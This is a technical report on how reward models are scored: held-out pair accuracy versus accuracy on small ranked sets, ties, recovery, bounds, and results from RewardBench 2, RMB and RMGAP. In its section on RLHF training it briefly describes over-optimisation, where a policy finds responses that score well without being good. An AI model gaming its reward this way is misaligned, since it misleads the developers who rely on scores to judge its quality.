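# Reward-model accuracy on held-out preference pairs and on small ranked sets: what each number shows

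## What is a reward model, and what do the two accuracy numbers measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to track how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores where human judgement would be too slow or expensive. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on its responses to prompts, using the reward model's scores in place of human judgements. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT, and most later work on reward models builds on that method.

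Developers usually judge a reward model by showing it pairs of responses it wasn't trained on and counting how often it gives the better response the higher score. In use, though, the model often has to rank a few answers to the same task or pick the best one. Accuracy on these small sets is a separate number from accuracy on pairs, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

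### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to grade an answer on an absolute scale but much easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Reward models are therefore usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *REWARDBENCH 2* that the labels may come from people, programs that check an answer against a known solution, or another language model acting as judge.

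Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer (which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word) and had the network output a single number instead.

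What remains is to connect scores to labels. Nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge picks item A over item B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, and the probability of preferring A to B for prompt $x$ becomes

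$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The predicted chance that a labeler prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 1.7 and B scores 0.7, the gap is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 41 and 40 give the same result. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

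Training then adjusts the network so that the labels it has seen become as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model orders correctly with a score gap of 1, and 1.31 for a pair that it misorders by the same gap. Training weights each pair by one minus the probability that the model gave to the label, so the misordered pair has a weight of 0.73, the correctly ordered pair has a weight of 0.27, and a pair that the model already gets right by a wide margin has a weight near zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as an implicit form of hard-example mining. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, points out that the procedure is ordinary logistic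 regression on score differences and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

When the InstructGPT researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data at the expense of new cases) after a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Lambert adds a second reason for the averaging. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would carry six times the weight of a prompt with four, because it generates six times as many pairs.

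The formula is a simplification, and one consequence of it is useful here. Labelers can be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model of this kind can't be, since it gives each response one number and numbers always line up. That is why a model that has only ever trained on pairs can order any set of responses at all. (There is also a version of the loss that trains on a whole ranking at once, the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when the ranking has two members.)

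### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Before training, developers set some preference pairs aside. Validation accuracy is the share of these held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher:

$$\text{validation accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of held-out pairs with } r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)}{\text{number of held-out pairs}}.$$

Random scores would get 50%. A correct pair counts once whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 5. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, where their formal definition of accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the outputs.

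Results from Ouyang and colleagues give a sense of typical values. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgements were in the training data. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

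A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labelers agree, so matching that rate doesn't mean the model has hit a ceiling. Suppose that on every pair each labeler independently picks the majority's favourite with probability q. Two labelers then agree with probability q² + (1−q)², which equals 72.6% when q is about 84%. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single labeler's choice about 84% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because real pairs differ in how contested they are. A validation accuracy in the low seventies can reflect noisy labels, a mediocre model or some of both, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

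Developers watch validation accuracy mostly because it is so easy to compute. The labeled pairs already exist in the same format as the training data, and the model only has to score each response once. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the manual page for a widely used open-source trainer, lists accuracy among the figures the trainer records automatically during training and evaluation, along with the loss and the average gap. Lambert suggests that learners build a check of 50 to 200 examples, small enough to run while still tuning the training settings.

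Measuring how well a reward model works in use takes much more computation than measuring its accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models pick answers by generating 16 candidate responses per prompt for seven separate evaluations and having every reward model rank them. They also ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and tested the resulting language models on nine tasks. Few developers will do that for every checkpoint, so an accuracy score that is quick to compute is very useful if it predicts these results.

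### Accuracy on ranked tasks

A ranked task is one prompt with a small set of candidate responses, where we know their order of quality or at least which is best. Examples include any ranking by the InstructGPT contractors and a maths problem with one correct solution and several wrong ones.

Benchmarks have been moving towards tests with more than two candidates. In all but one category, which is for questions with several right answers, Malik and colleagues give the reward model one good response and three bad ones, and the model passes if it scores the good one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time with four candidates and 50% of the time on pairs, so a score of 60% is weak on pairs but fairly respectable with four. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences, reports both kinds of figure. It describes the test with several candidates as stricter,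 because the model fails an item if any alternative outscores the preferred response.

This report calls accuracy on ranked tasks *effective accuracy*, because it measures how well the scores do the job they are used for. Unless stated otherwise, it is the share of pairs within each task that the scores order correctly, averaged over the tasks. It could also be measured by how often the best candidate gets the top score or how often the whole order is right, but the pairwise measure is closer to validation accuracy. Validation accuracy and effective accuracy are then both percentages of correctly ordered pairs with a 50% chance level, which makes it easy to treat them as interchangeable.

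The two accuracy numbers can still differ because they count different pairs. Validation pairs are whatever the dataset's builders collected. The pairs in a ranked task are all the comparisons among one group of candidates. Some compare a good answer with a very poor one, and others compare two answers that a careful reader would struggle to rank.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, in which a language model generates N responses to one prompt and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This is a ranking task in which nobody knows the correct answer in advance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a typical set-up. A single 7-billion-parameter model generates eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two other reward models judge the reward model's pick, with random choice as a baseline.

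Filtering is similar, but it compares responses across prompts. A developer scores a large collection of responses to many different prompts and keeps those above some threshold, typically to make a cleaner training set. The same threshold applies to an essay about Rome and a Python function.

The most ambitious use is training. The language model that produces the responses is then called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm that recurs in the evidence is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. PPO raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected, lowers the probability of those that scored worse, and limits how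 much any single update can change the policy. (RLOO and GRPO, two newer algorithms, do the same job with a different way of working out what to expect.)

In RLHF there is usually a second brake. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score, so that for a response $y$ the policy $\pi$ earns

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become far more likely than it was at the start must score correspondingly higher to be worth producing. The researchers added the term to limit over-optimisation, meaning that the policy finds responses which score well without being good. Training also differs from the other two uses in that the candidates keep changing: as the policy learns, the reward model has to score responses unlike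 those it scored an hour earlier.

### Adding a constant to every score for one prompt

Suppose a reward model gives four responses to a prompt the scores 1.2, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.1. Add 10 to each: 11.2, 10.9, 9.7 and 8.9. Every gap is what it was, so every pair has the same winner and the four responses stand in the same order. In symbols, replace $r(x,y)$ by $r(x,y)+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ may be different for each prompt but is the same for all responses to that prompt. Then

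$$\big[r(x,A)+C(x)\big]-\big[r(x,B)+C(x)\big]=r(x,A)-r(x,B).$$

Validation accuracy only compares two responses to the same prompt, and effective accuracy only compares responses within the same task. Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore changes neither number, even if the constant is large or varies widely between prompts.

The training loss doesn't change either, so the data don't determine the constants. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on combining several reward models, calls the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined for this reason. Two reward models could fit the same labels equally well yet differ by a constant in all their scores for a given prompt, which would make the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. The paper adds a term to the loss that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards zero.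 Hugging Face offers this term as an option in its trainer. Ouyang and colleagues made a cruder adjustment before reinforcement learning, shifting all the scores by the same amount so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero.

The per-prompt constants don't affect which response best-of-N picks, since all N candidates share the same one. Filtering compares scores from different prompts, so the constants can make it keep the wrong responses, and neither accuracy number would show this.

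For best-of-N, the practical question is how well a reward model that is right on, for example, 75% of held-out pairs will order four candidate answers to a single task.

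## How is accuracy on a ranked set calculated?

Suppose a prompt has four candidate answers, A, B, C and D, known to rank in that order from best to worst. To test a reward model on this task, an evaluator runs it once per answer, giving it only the prompt and that answer. The evaluator then sorts the answers by the model's scores, compares the result with the true order, and combines the results over many tasks.

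Take two made-up reward models that give these scores:

| | A | B | C | D | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | B, A, C, D |
| Model 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | A, D, C, B |

Model 1 ranks the four answers correctly except that it swaps the best two. Model 2 ranks the best answer first but reverses the order of the other three. Either model could count as more accurate, depending on how the evaluator compares each ranking with the correct one.

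### Counting pairs

Four candidates form six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Model 1 gets only AB wrong, so its within-set pair accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Model 2 gets the three pairs that include A right and the other three wrong, which makes 50%. Random scores would also average 50%, whatever the number of candidates. (One small set is weak evidence, though. Of the 24 possible orders of four candidates, four get at least five pairs right, so random scores would do as well as Model 1 on one task in six.)

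To write this as a formula, let $P_t$ be all the pairs in task $t$ where candidate $i$ is truly better than candidate $j$, and let $r_i$ and $r_j$ be their scores. Then

$$a_t=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_t}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i>r_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r_i=r_j]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correctly ordered pair earns one point, a tie earns half a point, and a misordered pair earns nothing. The last step is to average over the $T$ tasks:

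$$\text{effective accuracy}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t.$$

If Model 1 gets five of six pairs right on this task, four of six on a second and all six on a third, its effective accuracy is the mean, (0.83 + 0.67 + 1)/3, which is again 83%. Every task counts equally in this average, even if some have many more candidates than others. Razin and colleagues also compute accuracy over pairs of outputs for each prompt, then average over prompts.

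Statisticians more often report the agreement between two rankings as Kendall's tau, the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of misordered pairs, divided by the total. Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Model 1 has a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and Model 2 has a tau of (3 − 3)/6, or 0. Without ties, every pair is either right or wrong, so

$$a_t=\frac{\tau_t+1}{2}.$$

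Tau and pair accuracy give the same information on different scales. A tau of 0.3 is equivalent to a pair accuracy of 65%, although the first can look poor and the second respectable.

### The winner, the whole order and the quality gained

Each misordered pair lowers pair accuracy by the same amount. Swapping A and B gets one pair wrong, and so does swapping C and D, but only the first mistake changes which answer a user would receive under best-of-N. Top-1 accuracy gives a task 1 if the best candidate has the highest score and 0 otherwise, so Model 1 gets 0 and Model 2 gets 1. Random scoring picks the best of $n$ candidates $1/n$ of the time, so the chance level falls as the set grows.

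Exact-order accuracy, the strictest measure, counts a task as correct only if every candidate is in its right place. Both models fail this test. Random scores would put $n$ candidates in the right order with probability $1/n!$, which is 1 in 24 for four candidates and 1 in 362,880 for nine, the largest set that the InstructGPT contractors ranked. Even a very good reward model can rarely get nine answers in exactly the right order, so I expect this measure to be useful only for very small sets.

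None of these measures takes account of how much better one answer is than another. Recovery does, but it needs a quality value for every candidate instead of just an order. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines it as

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\bar q_{\text{model}}-\bar q_{\text{random}}}{\bar q_{\text{perfect}}-\bar q_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $\bar q$ is the average quality of the chosen answers when the model chooses, when chance chooses, and when someone who knows the true qualities chooses. Zero means no better than random and 100% means perfect. Because the averaging comes before the division, tasks with widely spread qualities have more influence on the result, and tasks where all the candidates are equally good have none.

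Landesberg gives an example with four candidate answers, A to D, whose qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425. Model 2 picks A and recovers 100% of the possible gain over a random choice. Model 1 orders five of the six pairs correctly but picks B. Its recovery is (0.70 − 0.7425)/(0.90 − 0.7425), or −27%, which means its pick is worse than a random choice would be on average.

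That result depends on the gaps in quality. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.20, Model 1 would still pick B, but its recovery would be 93%, because B is nearly as good as A and much better than a random pick. Its pair accuracy and top-1 accuracy would not change.

| Measure | Chance level, n candidates | Chance level, four candidates | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-set pair accuracy | 1/2 | 50% | 83% | 50% |
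| Top-1 accuracy | 1/n | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Exact-order accuracy | 1/n! | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Recovery (qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69, 0.68) | 0 | 0% | −27% | 100% |

### Which use favours which model

Model 2 is the better choice for best-of-4 on this task because it picks A, and the order of the other answers doesn't matter. Model 1 is better for most other jobs. If a developer wants a shortlist of two for a human to read, Model 1 keeps A and B, while Model 2 keeps A and D, the worst answer. If the aim is to discard the worst answer, Model 1 correctly drops D, but Model 2 drops B. Training a policy also uses the scores of answers below the top one, so Model 2's mistakes there would do harm that doesn't show up in best-of-4 results.

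Which of the two models does better depends on how many answers the system draws, even though the scores stay the same. If the system draws two of the four answers at random and keeps the higher-scored one, Model 1 keeps the better answer in five of the six possible pairs and Model 2 in three. These fractions are the models' pair accuracies, so pair accuracy can be understood as the success rate at best-of-2. If the system draws three answers, there are four possible sets, and Model 1 picks the best answer in two of them and Model 2 in three. If it draws all four, only Model 2 picks the best answer.

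### Ties in the scores

A reward model that outputs a number with many decimal places rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score. Ties are common when a general-purpose language model rates each answer on a fixed scale. If it uses only multiples of 5, it would give 85 to both an answer worth 84 and one worth 87, so the scores wouldn't show which is better.

Landesberg measured this on 5,000 prompts with four candidates each. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and 66.5% of pairs tied. On pairs where neither the judge nor the reference had a tie, they agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half lowered the figure to 55.2%, much closer to the 50% expected by chance. The lower figure better describes what a user would get, since a system that has to choose between tied answers can only guess. Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, not far above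 the 25% that four distinct candidates would give by chance, and recovery was 21.0%.

If only the scores contain ties, accuracy under the half-point rule still equals (τ + 1)/2, provided that tau is the plain version with all pairs in the denominator. But Landesberg reports tau-b, which shrinks the denominator to correct for ties. The formula would convert the average tau-b of 0.26 to 63%, well above the tie-aware figure of 55.2%.

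To test whether the judge could distinguish answers it had rated equally, Landesberg showed GPT-5 both answers at once and asked which was better, on 7,000 matched pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and tie-aware accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate ratings had tied but the reference ranked one answer higher. The side-by-side judge chose an answer in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs were easy controls that set a helpful answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which somewhat inflates the overall accuracies. The result on previously tied pairs is still good evidence that the judge could distinguish many of these answers and that rating them separately had obscured this.

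A further experiment by Landesberg is less convincing because the raw ratings already took only about 20 values, so forcing them onto a 20-step scale removed little detail. Recovery barely changed, and Landesberg concluded from this that coarseness isn't the full explanation.

Evaluators don't all give half a point for a tie. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, where they test whether automated reviewers write more comments on weak scientific papers than on strong ones and score equal counts as 0.5. Razin and colleagues compare the sign of the score gap with the sign of the true quality gap. They treat zero as its own sign, so a tied score is correct only if the two outputs are equally good. For a judge with 66.5% ties, choosing half credit over no credit would raise pair accuracy by about 30 points, so the published accuracy of a judge that ties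 often is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

Top-1 accuracy handles ties by picking at random among the answers with the highest score, which is the equivalent of giving half a point for a tied pair. The best answer is picked half the time if it shares the top score with one other answer, and a quarter of the time, the same as chance, if all four answers tie.

### Several equally good answers

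The reference order can also have ties. Two answers may both be correct, or a human rater may have given both a 3 out of 5. The formula above excludes such pairs because $P_t$ contains only pairs with a better and a worse member. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a protocol for evaluating how reward models select training data, also counts only pairs whose ratings differ. This leaves no pairs to score for 57 prompts in its data from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers, because all four responses to each prompt had the same rating.

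Dropping these pairs is reasonable, but accuracy then doesn't reflect how the reward model scores tied answers. Two answers rated 3 may differ in ways that a reader would notice if they were side by side, but ranking them correctly doesn't raise the model's accuracy. And if the answers are equally good, scoring one much higher than the other doesn't lower it.

Ties in the reference also change some of the chance levels. With one correct answer and three wrong ones, only three of the six pairs count, though random scores still get half of them right on average. Chance top-1 accuracy stays at 25%, but it would be 50% if two of the four answers were correct and either counted as right. If every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, random scores succeed only one time in six with two correct and two wrong answers, and one time in 120 with seven correct and three wrong.

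### What RewardBench 2 and RMB count

The measures a benchmark can use depend on what its builders know about the candidates. For most of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues know only that one answer is right and three are wrong. On the instruction-following prompts, for example, a program checks whether each answer obeys a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. Nobody has ranked the three wrong answers, and there may be no sensible way to rank them. Exact-order accuracy can't be calculated without a full ranking, so top-1 accuracy is the natural choice.

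The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: 475 on factuality, 160 on precise instruction following, 183 on maths, 450 on safety, 495 on focus (whether an answer stays on topic) and 102 in a domain called Ties. The first five use top-1 accuracy.

Ties covers questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score combines a test of whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one with a test of whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.1 does well on both. If it gave red 5.0, green 1.5 and brown 1.1, pair accuracy would still be perfect, but the gap between two equally good answers would be 3.5 and the gap between green and brown only 0.4. Malik and colleagues care about the difference because a policy trained on the second set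 of scores would gain more reward by always saying red than by avoiding brown.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt has nearly five times the weight of one focus prompt. The highest-scoring model in the paper averages 84.1%, with domain scores from 66.3% on instruction following to 98.4% on focus. Weighting each domain by its number of prompts would raise its average to about 88.7%.

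Malik and colleagues scored language models acting as judges separately. They tried two methods, asking the judge to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer on its own from 1 to 10, and reported whichever worked better for that judge. The ratings often tied, so a correct answer that shared the top rating earned 0.5 in a two-way tie, 0.33 in a three-way tie and 0.25 in a four-way tie. This partial credit equals the average score from choosing at random among the tied answers, without the noise a random choice would add.

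RMB, a benchmark from a group mostly at Fudan University, has two parts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, collected answers from 14 language models and had GPT-4 rate each one on a five-point scale. One part of the benchmark consists of ordinary preference pairs. The other has 3,786 lists, 2,109 for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness, each with one winner and between two and five losers. A reward model passes a list only if the winner outscores every loser:

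$$\text{list accuracy}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{L_i}\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,w_i)>r(x_i,l_{ij})\big],$$

where $M$ is the number of lists, $w_i$ is the winner of list $i$ and $l_{i1},\dots,l_{iL_i}$ are its losers. A single failed comparison turns the whole product to zero. The inequality is strict, so a tie with any loser is also a failure, which makes RMB harsher on tied scores than RewardBench 2.

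The chance level depends on the length of the list. A model that scores responses at random would pass a third of the lists with two losers and a sixth of those with five. The same models also score well below their pair accuracy on the lists. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model, got 78.1% of the helpfulness pairs right and passed 62.7% of the helpfulness lists.

In RMB, any answer rated higher than at least two others can be the "winner" of a list, even if it isn't the best answer to the prompt, and one prompt can supply several lists. In the A-B-C-D example, A could be the winner of a list with B, C and D as losers, and B could be the winner of a second list with C and D as losers. Model 1 fails the first list and passes the second, and Model 2 does the reverse. If the benchmark included both lists, both models would score 50%, although Model 1's top-1 accuracy is 0% and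 Model 2's is 100%. RMB's list accuracy therefore depends partly on whether a model picks the best answer and partly on how it orders the rest.

The reference order in RMB is uncertain. When Zhou and colleagues had human annotators compare a sample of the pairs, the annotators' agreement with GPT-4's ratings was 75.4% for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. A reward model can fail a list because it agrees with the humans rather than GPT-4, and this is more likely on a longer list.

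Other benchmarks offer several measures. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, provide 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, all checked for correctness, and evaluate reward models on 12 metrics. If 8 of a prompt's 32 responses are correct, there are 192 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, and a random pick from the 32 is correct 25% of the time. *RMGAP* also measures whether a reward model ranks the candidates consistently after the prompt is paraphrased, which a model can fail to do even when it picks the right winner.

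### Effective accuracy is a working definition

Research on reward models doesn't seem to have a standard formula for "effective accuracy", and someone else could reasonably use the term for top-1 accuracy. The closest published quantity is probably Landesberg's tie-aware agreement, $p_{\text{eff}}$, which, like the working definition used here, counts unresolved ties as half.

Pair accuracy has the same chance level for every set size, so sets of three and sets of nine can be averaged together without a correction. It also uses every comparison that the reference order supports, whereas top-1 accuracy reduces each task to a single pass or fail. But Model 1 gets 83% pair accuracy on a task where it would select the wrong answer. Anyone who plans to use a reward model only for best-of-N should therefore also look at top-1 accuracy or recovery at the intended N.

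## How far does pair accuracy fix accuracy on a set?

Pair accuracy is cheap to measure, so it would be convenient if developers could convert it into top-1 accuracy or recovery. Arithmetic alone gives part of the conversion. The rest depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes, and only evidence can settle that. To isolate the arithmetic, assume that the pairs come from the same candidate sets the model has to rank and that every label is correct. (Validation pairs often come from elsewhere, which adds another source of error.)

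### Why multiplying pair accuracies fails

In each set, the best candidate is the winner and the others are the losers. Let p be the share of winner-loser pairs in which the winner gets the higher score. The winner of a four-candidate set must outscore three losers, so if p is 0.70, a natural guess for top-1 accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. For n candidates, the guess is $p^{\,n-1}$.

Random scores are a counterexample. With p = 1/2, the formula predicts that they pick the winner from four candidates 1/8 of the time, but they pick it 1/4 of the time.

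The formula treats the three comparisons as independent, although the winner's score appears in all of them. A winner that has outscored one loser probably has a high score, which makes it more likely to outscore the next. With random scores, its chance is 1/2 against the first loser, 2/3 against the second if it beat the first, and 3/4 against the third if it beat both, so its chance of beating all three is 1/4. RM-Mistral-7B, one of the models tested on *RMGAP*, matches these random-score results almost exactly, with 50.01% accuracy on pairs and 25.15% on sets of four.

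The power formula is also too low for many reward models that do better than chance. Let F be the chance that a loser scores below the winner, given the winner's score in that task. If the losers' scores are otherwise independent, then

$$p=\mathbb{E}[F],\qquad \text{top-1 accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\big[F^{\,n-1}\big]\ \ge\ \big(\mathbb{E}[F]\big)^{n-1}=p^{\,n-1}.$$

With three or more candidates, the two sides are equal only if F never varies. But the losers' scores may not be independent, in which case top-1 accuracy can fall below $p^{\,n-1}$, so the formula doesn't guarantee a minimum.

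### The limits that always hold

A set of 100 tasks with four candidates each contains 300 winner-against-loser pairs, and a reward model with p = 0.70 gets 90 of them wrong. A task fails if it contains at least one of these errors, and it can contain at most three. If the errors fall in 90 different tasks, 10 tasks pass. If they fall three to a task, 30 tasks fail and 70 pass. Top-1 accuracy can therefore be anything from 10% to 70%.

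The same counting works for any n:

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-(n-1)(1-p)\big)\ \le\ \text{top-1 accuracy}\ \le\ p.$$

These limits hold for any distribution of scores. They also hold when scores are tied, provided that a tied pair counts as half correct and the system picks at random among tied top scores.

A reward model's accuracy on sets would be near the lower limit if, in most tasks, it ranked the winner below one decoy, such as a fluent wrong answer, and above everything else. It would be near the upper limit if the model misjudged some tasks completely and got the others right. For example, it might put correct answers last whenever they came in an unfamiliar format. Both patterns give the same p but need different fixes.

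The lower limit quickly stops being useful as sets grow. It is above zero only if p exceeds (n−2)/(n−1), which is 67% for four candidates and 93% for 16. To guarantee 90% top-1 accuracy on sets of four, p would have to be nearly 97%.

Which pairs go into p also matters. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a common way to build preference data: sample N responses, have a judge identify the best, and pair it with either a random one of the others or the worst one. Only accuracy on the best-against-random pairs estimates p. A reward model could score 100% on best-against-worst pairs and still have a top-1 accuracy of zero, because the second-best response might outscore the best one every time.

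Within-set pair accuracy counts every pair in the set, and three of the six pairs among four candidates don't involve the winner. A reward model that scores 70% across all six pairs could therefore have any top-1 accuracy. It could make all its mistakes among the losers and always pick the winner, or it could pick a loser on every task. Only a score above 5/6 guarantees that it picks the winner at least once. Model 1 scored exactly 5/6 in the earlier example and picked the wrong answer.

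### What RMGAP's two scores show

RMGAP is useful for comparing pair accuracy with accuracy on a set because it reports both for 24 models. Each item has four responses in different styles and prompts written to suit each of them. For example, one prompt asks for a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation that would hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop. The response that suits the prompt is the winner, and the other three are losers.

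By the benchmark's formulas, every pair sets the winner against a loser, so the limits above apply.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the top model on pairs, gets 69.97% of them right and passes 49.16% of the sets of four. That is well above the 34% from the power formula and between the limits of 10% and 70%. The model ranks an average of 0.90 losers above the winner per set, but these errors cluster in only 51% of the sets, so a failed set has about 1.8 losers above the winner.

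A better estimate than the power formula comes from assuming that all scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the winner's curve shifted upwards by a distance $\delta$. If φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below a given point, then

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{top-1 accuracy}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(s-\delta)\,\Phi(s)^{\,n-1}\,ds.$$

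The pair accuracy fixes $\delta$, and the integral then gives a prediction for sets of four.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Power formula | Shifted bell curves | Measured on sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 17.0% | 30.2% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 34.3% | 46.9% | 49.2% |

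The bell-curve estimate is slightly too low for all four models, by about two points at most, probably because some prompts are easier than others. Predicted top-1 accuracy rises faster and faster as p increases, so a mixture of easy and hard prompts has a higher average top-1 accuracy than prompts of equal difficulty with the same average p.

The paper concludes that high pairwise accuracy "does not necessarily translate into effective Best-of-N selection". That is true in general, but RMGAP's own results are weak evidence for it. The drop from 70% to 49% is roughly what we should expect from the same scores when there are four candidates instead of two. Four of the models have pair accuracies between 67% and 68%, and their accuracies on sets of four lie between 44.3% and 46.8%, although the limits would have allowed anything from about 1% to 68%. The best two models swap places between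 the measures, but they differ by only 0.2 points on pairs and 0.1 on sets, which is too little to mean much.

The bell-curve estimate fits less well for models that rate responses on a coarse scale, because RMGAP counts a tie as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10, gets 30.0% of pairs right and passes 9.6% of sets, both worse than chance. The estimate assumes that ties don't occur, so it isn't useful for this model.

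The close fit for the other models might also not hold on other tasks. The losing answers in RMGAP are competent but written in the wrong style. In a set of maths solutions, one wrong answer may be much more convincing than the rest, which is the decoy pattern that pushes top-1 accuracy towards its lower limit.

### From pair accuracy to recovery

To predict recovery, we also need to know how the scores relate to answer quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the quality and noise are both normally distributed.

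Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality among the responses to one prompt. It is 1 if there is no noise and 0 if the score is all noise. Let a be the pair accuracy for two responses drawn at random. Wen and colleagues write a as an integral and solve it numerically, but a standard result about normal variables gives a short formula:

$$a=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Recovery is even simpler. Write $e_n$ for the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. Perfect selection from n candidates gains $e_n$ standard deviations of quality over a random choice. The reward model's pick is also $e_n$ standard deviations above average, but in score. On average, only a fraction ρ of this advantage carries over to quality, since part of any high score is lucky noise. Therefore

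$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\rho\,e_n}{e_n}=\rho=\sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big).$$

The number of candidates cancels, so recovery is the same for every n.

| Pair accuracy, a | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, normal model | 0% | 16% | 31% | 59% | 71% | 81% | 95% |

Raising pair accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 31 points of recovery, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 14. A reward model with mediocre pair accuracy can therefore be quite useful for selection. Extra candidates also still help, even though recovery stays constant. With a pair accuracy of 70%, picking from 16 candidates gains 1.04 standard deviations of quality, about as much as perfect selection from four.

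RMGAP's 69.97% can't go into this table, because it comes from winner-against-loser pairs instead of random ones.

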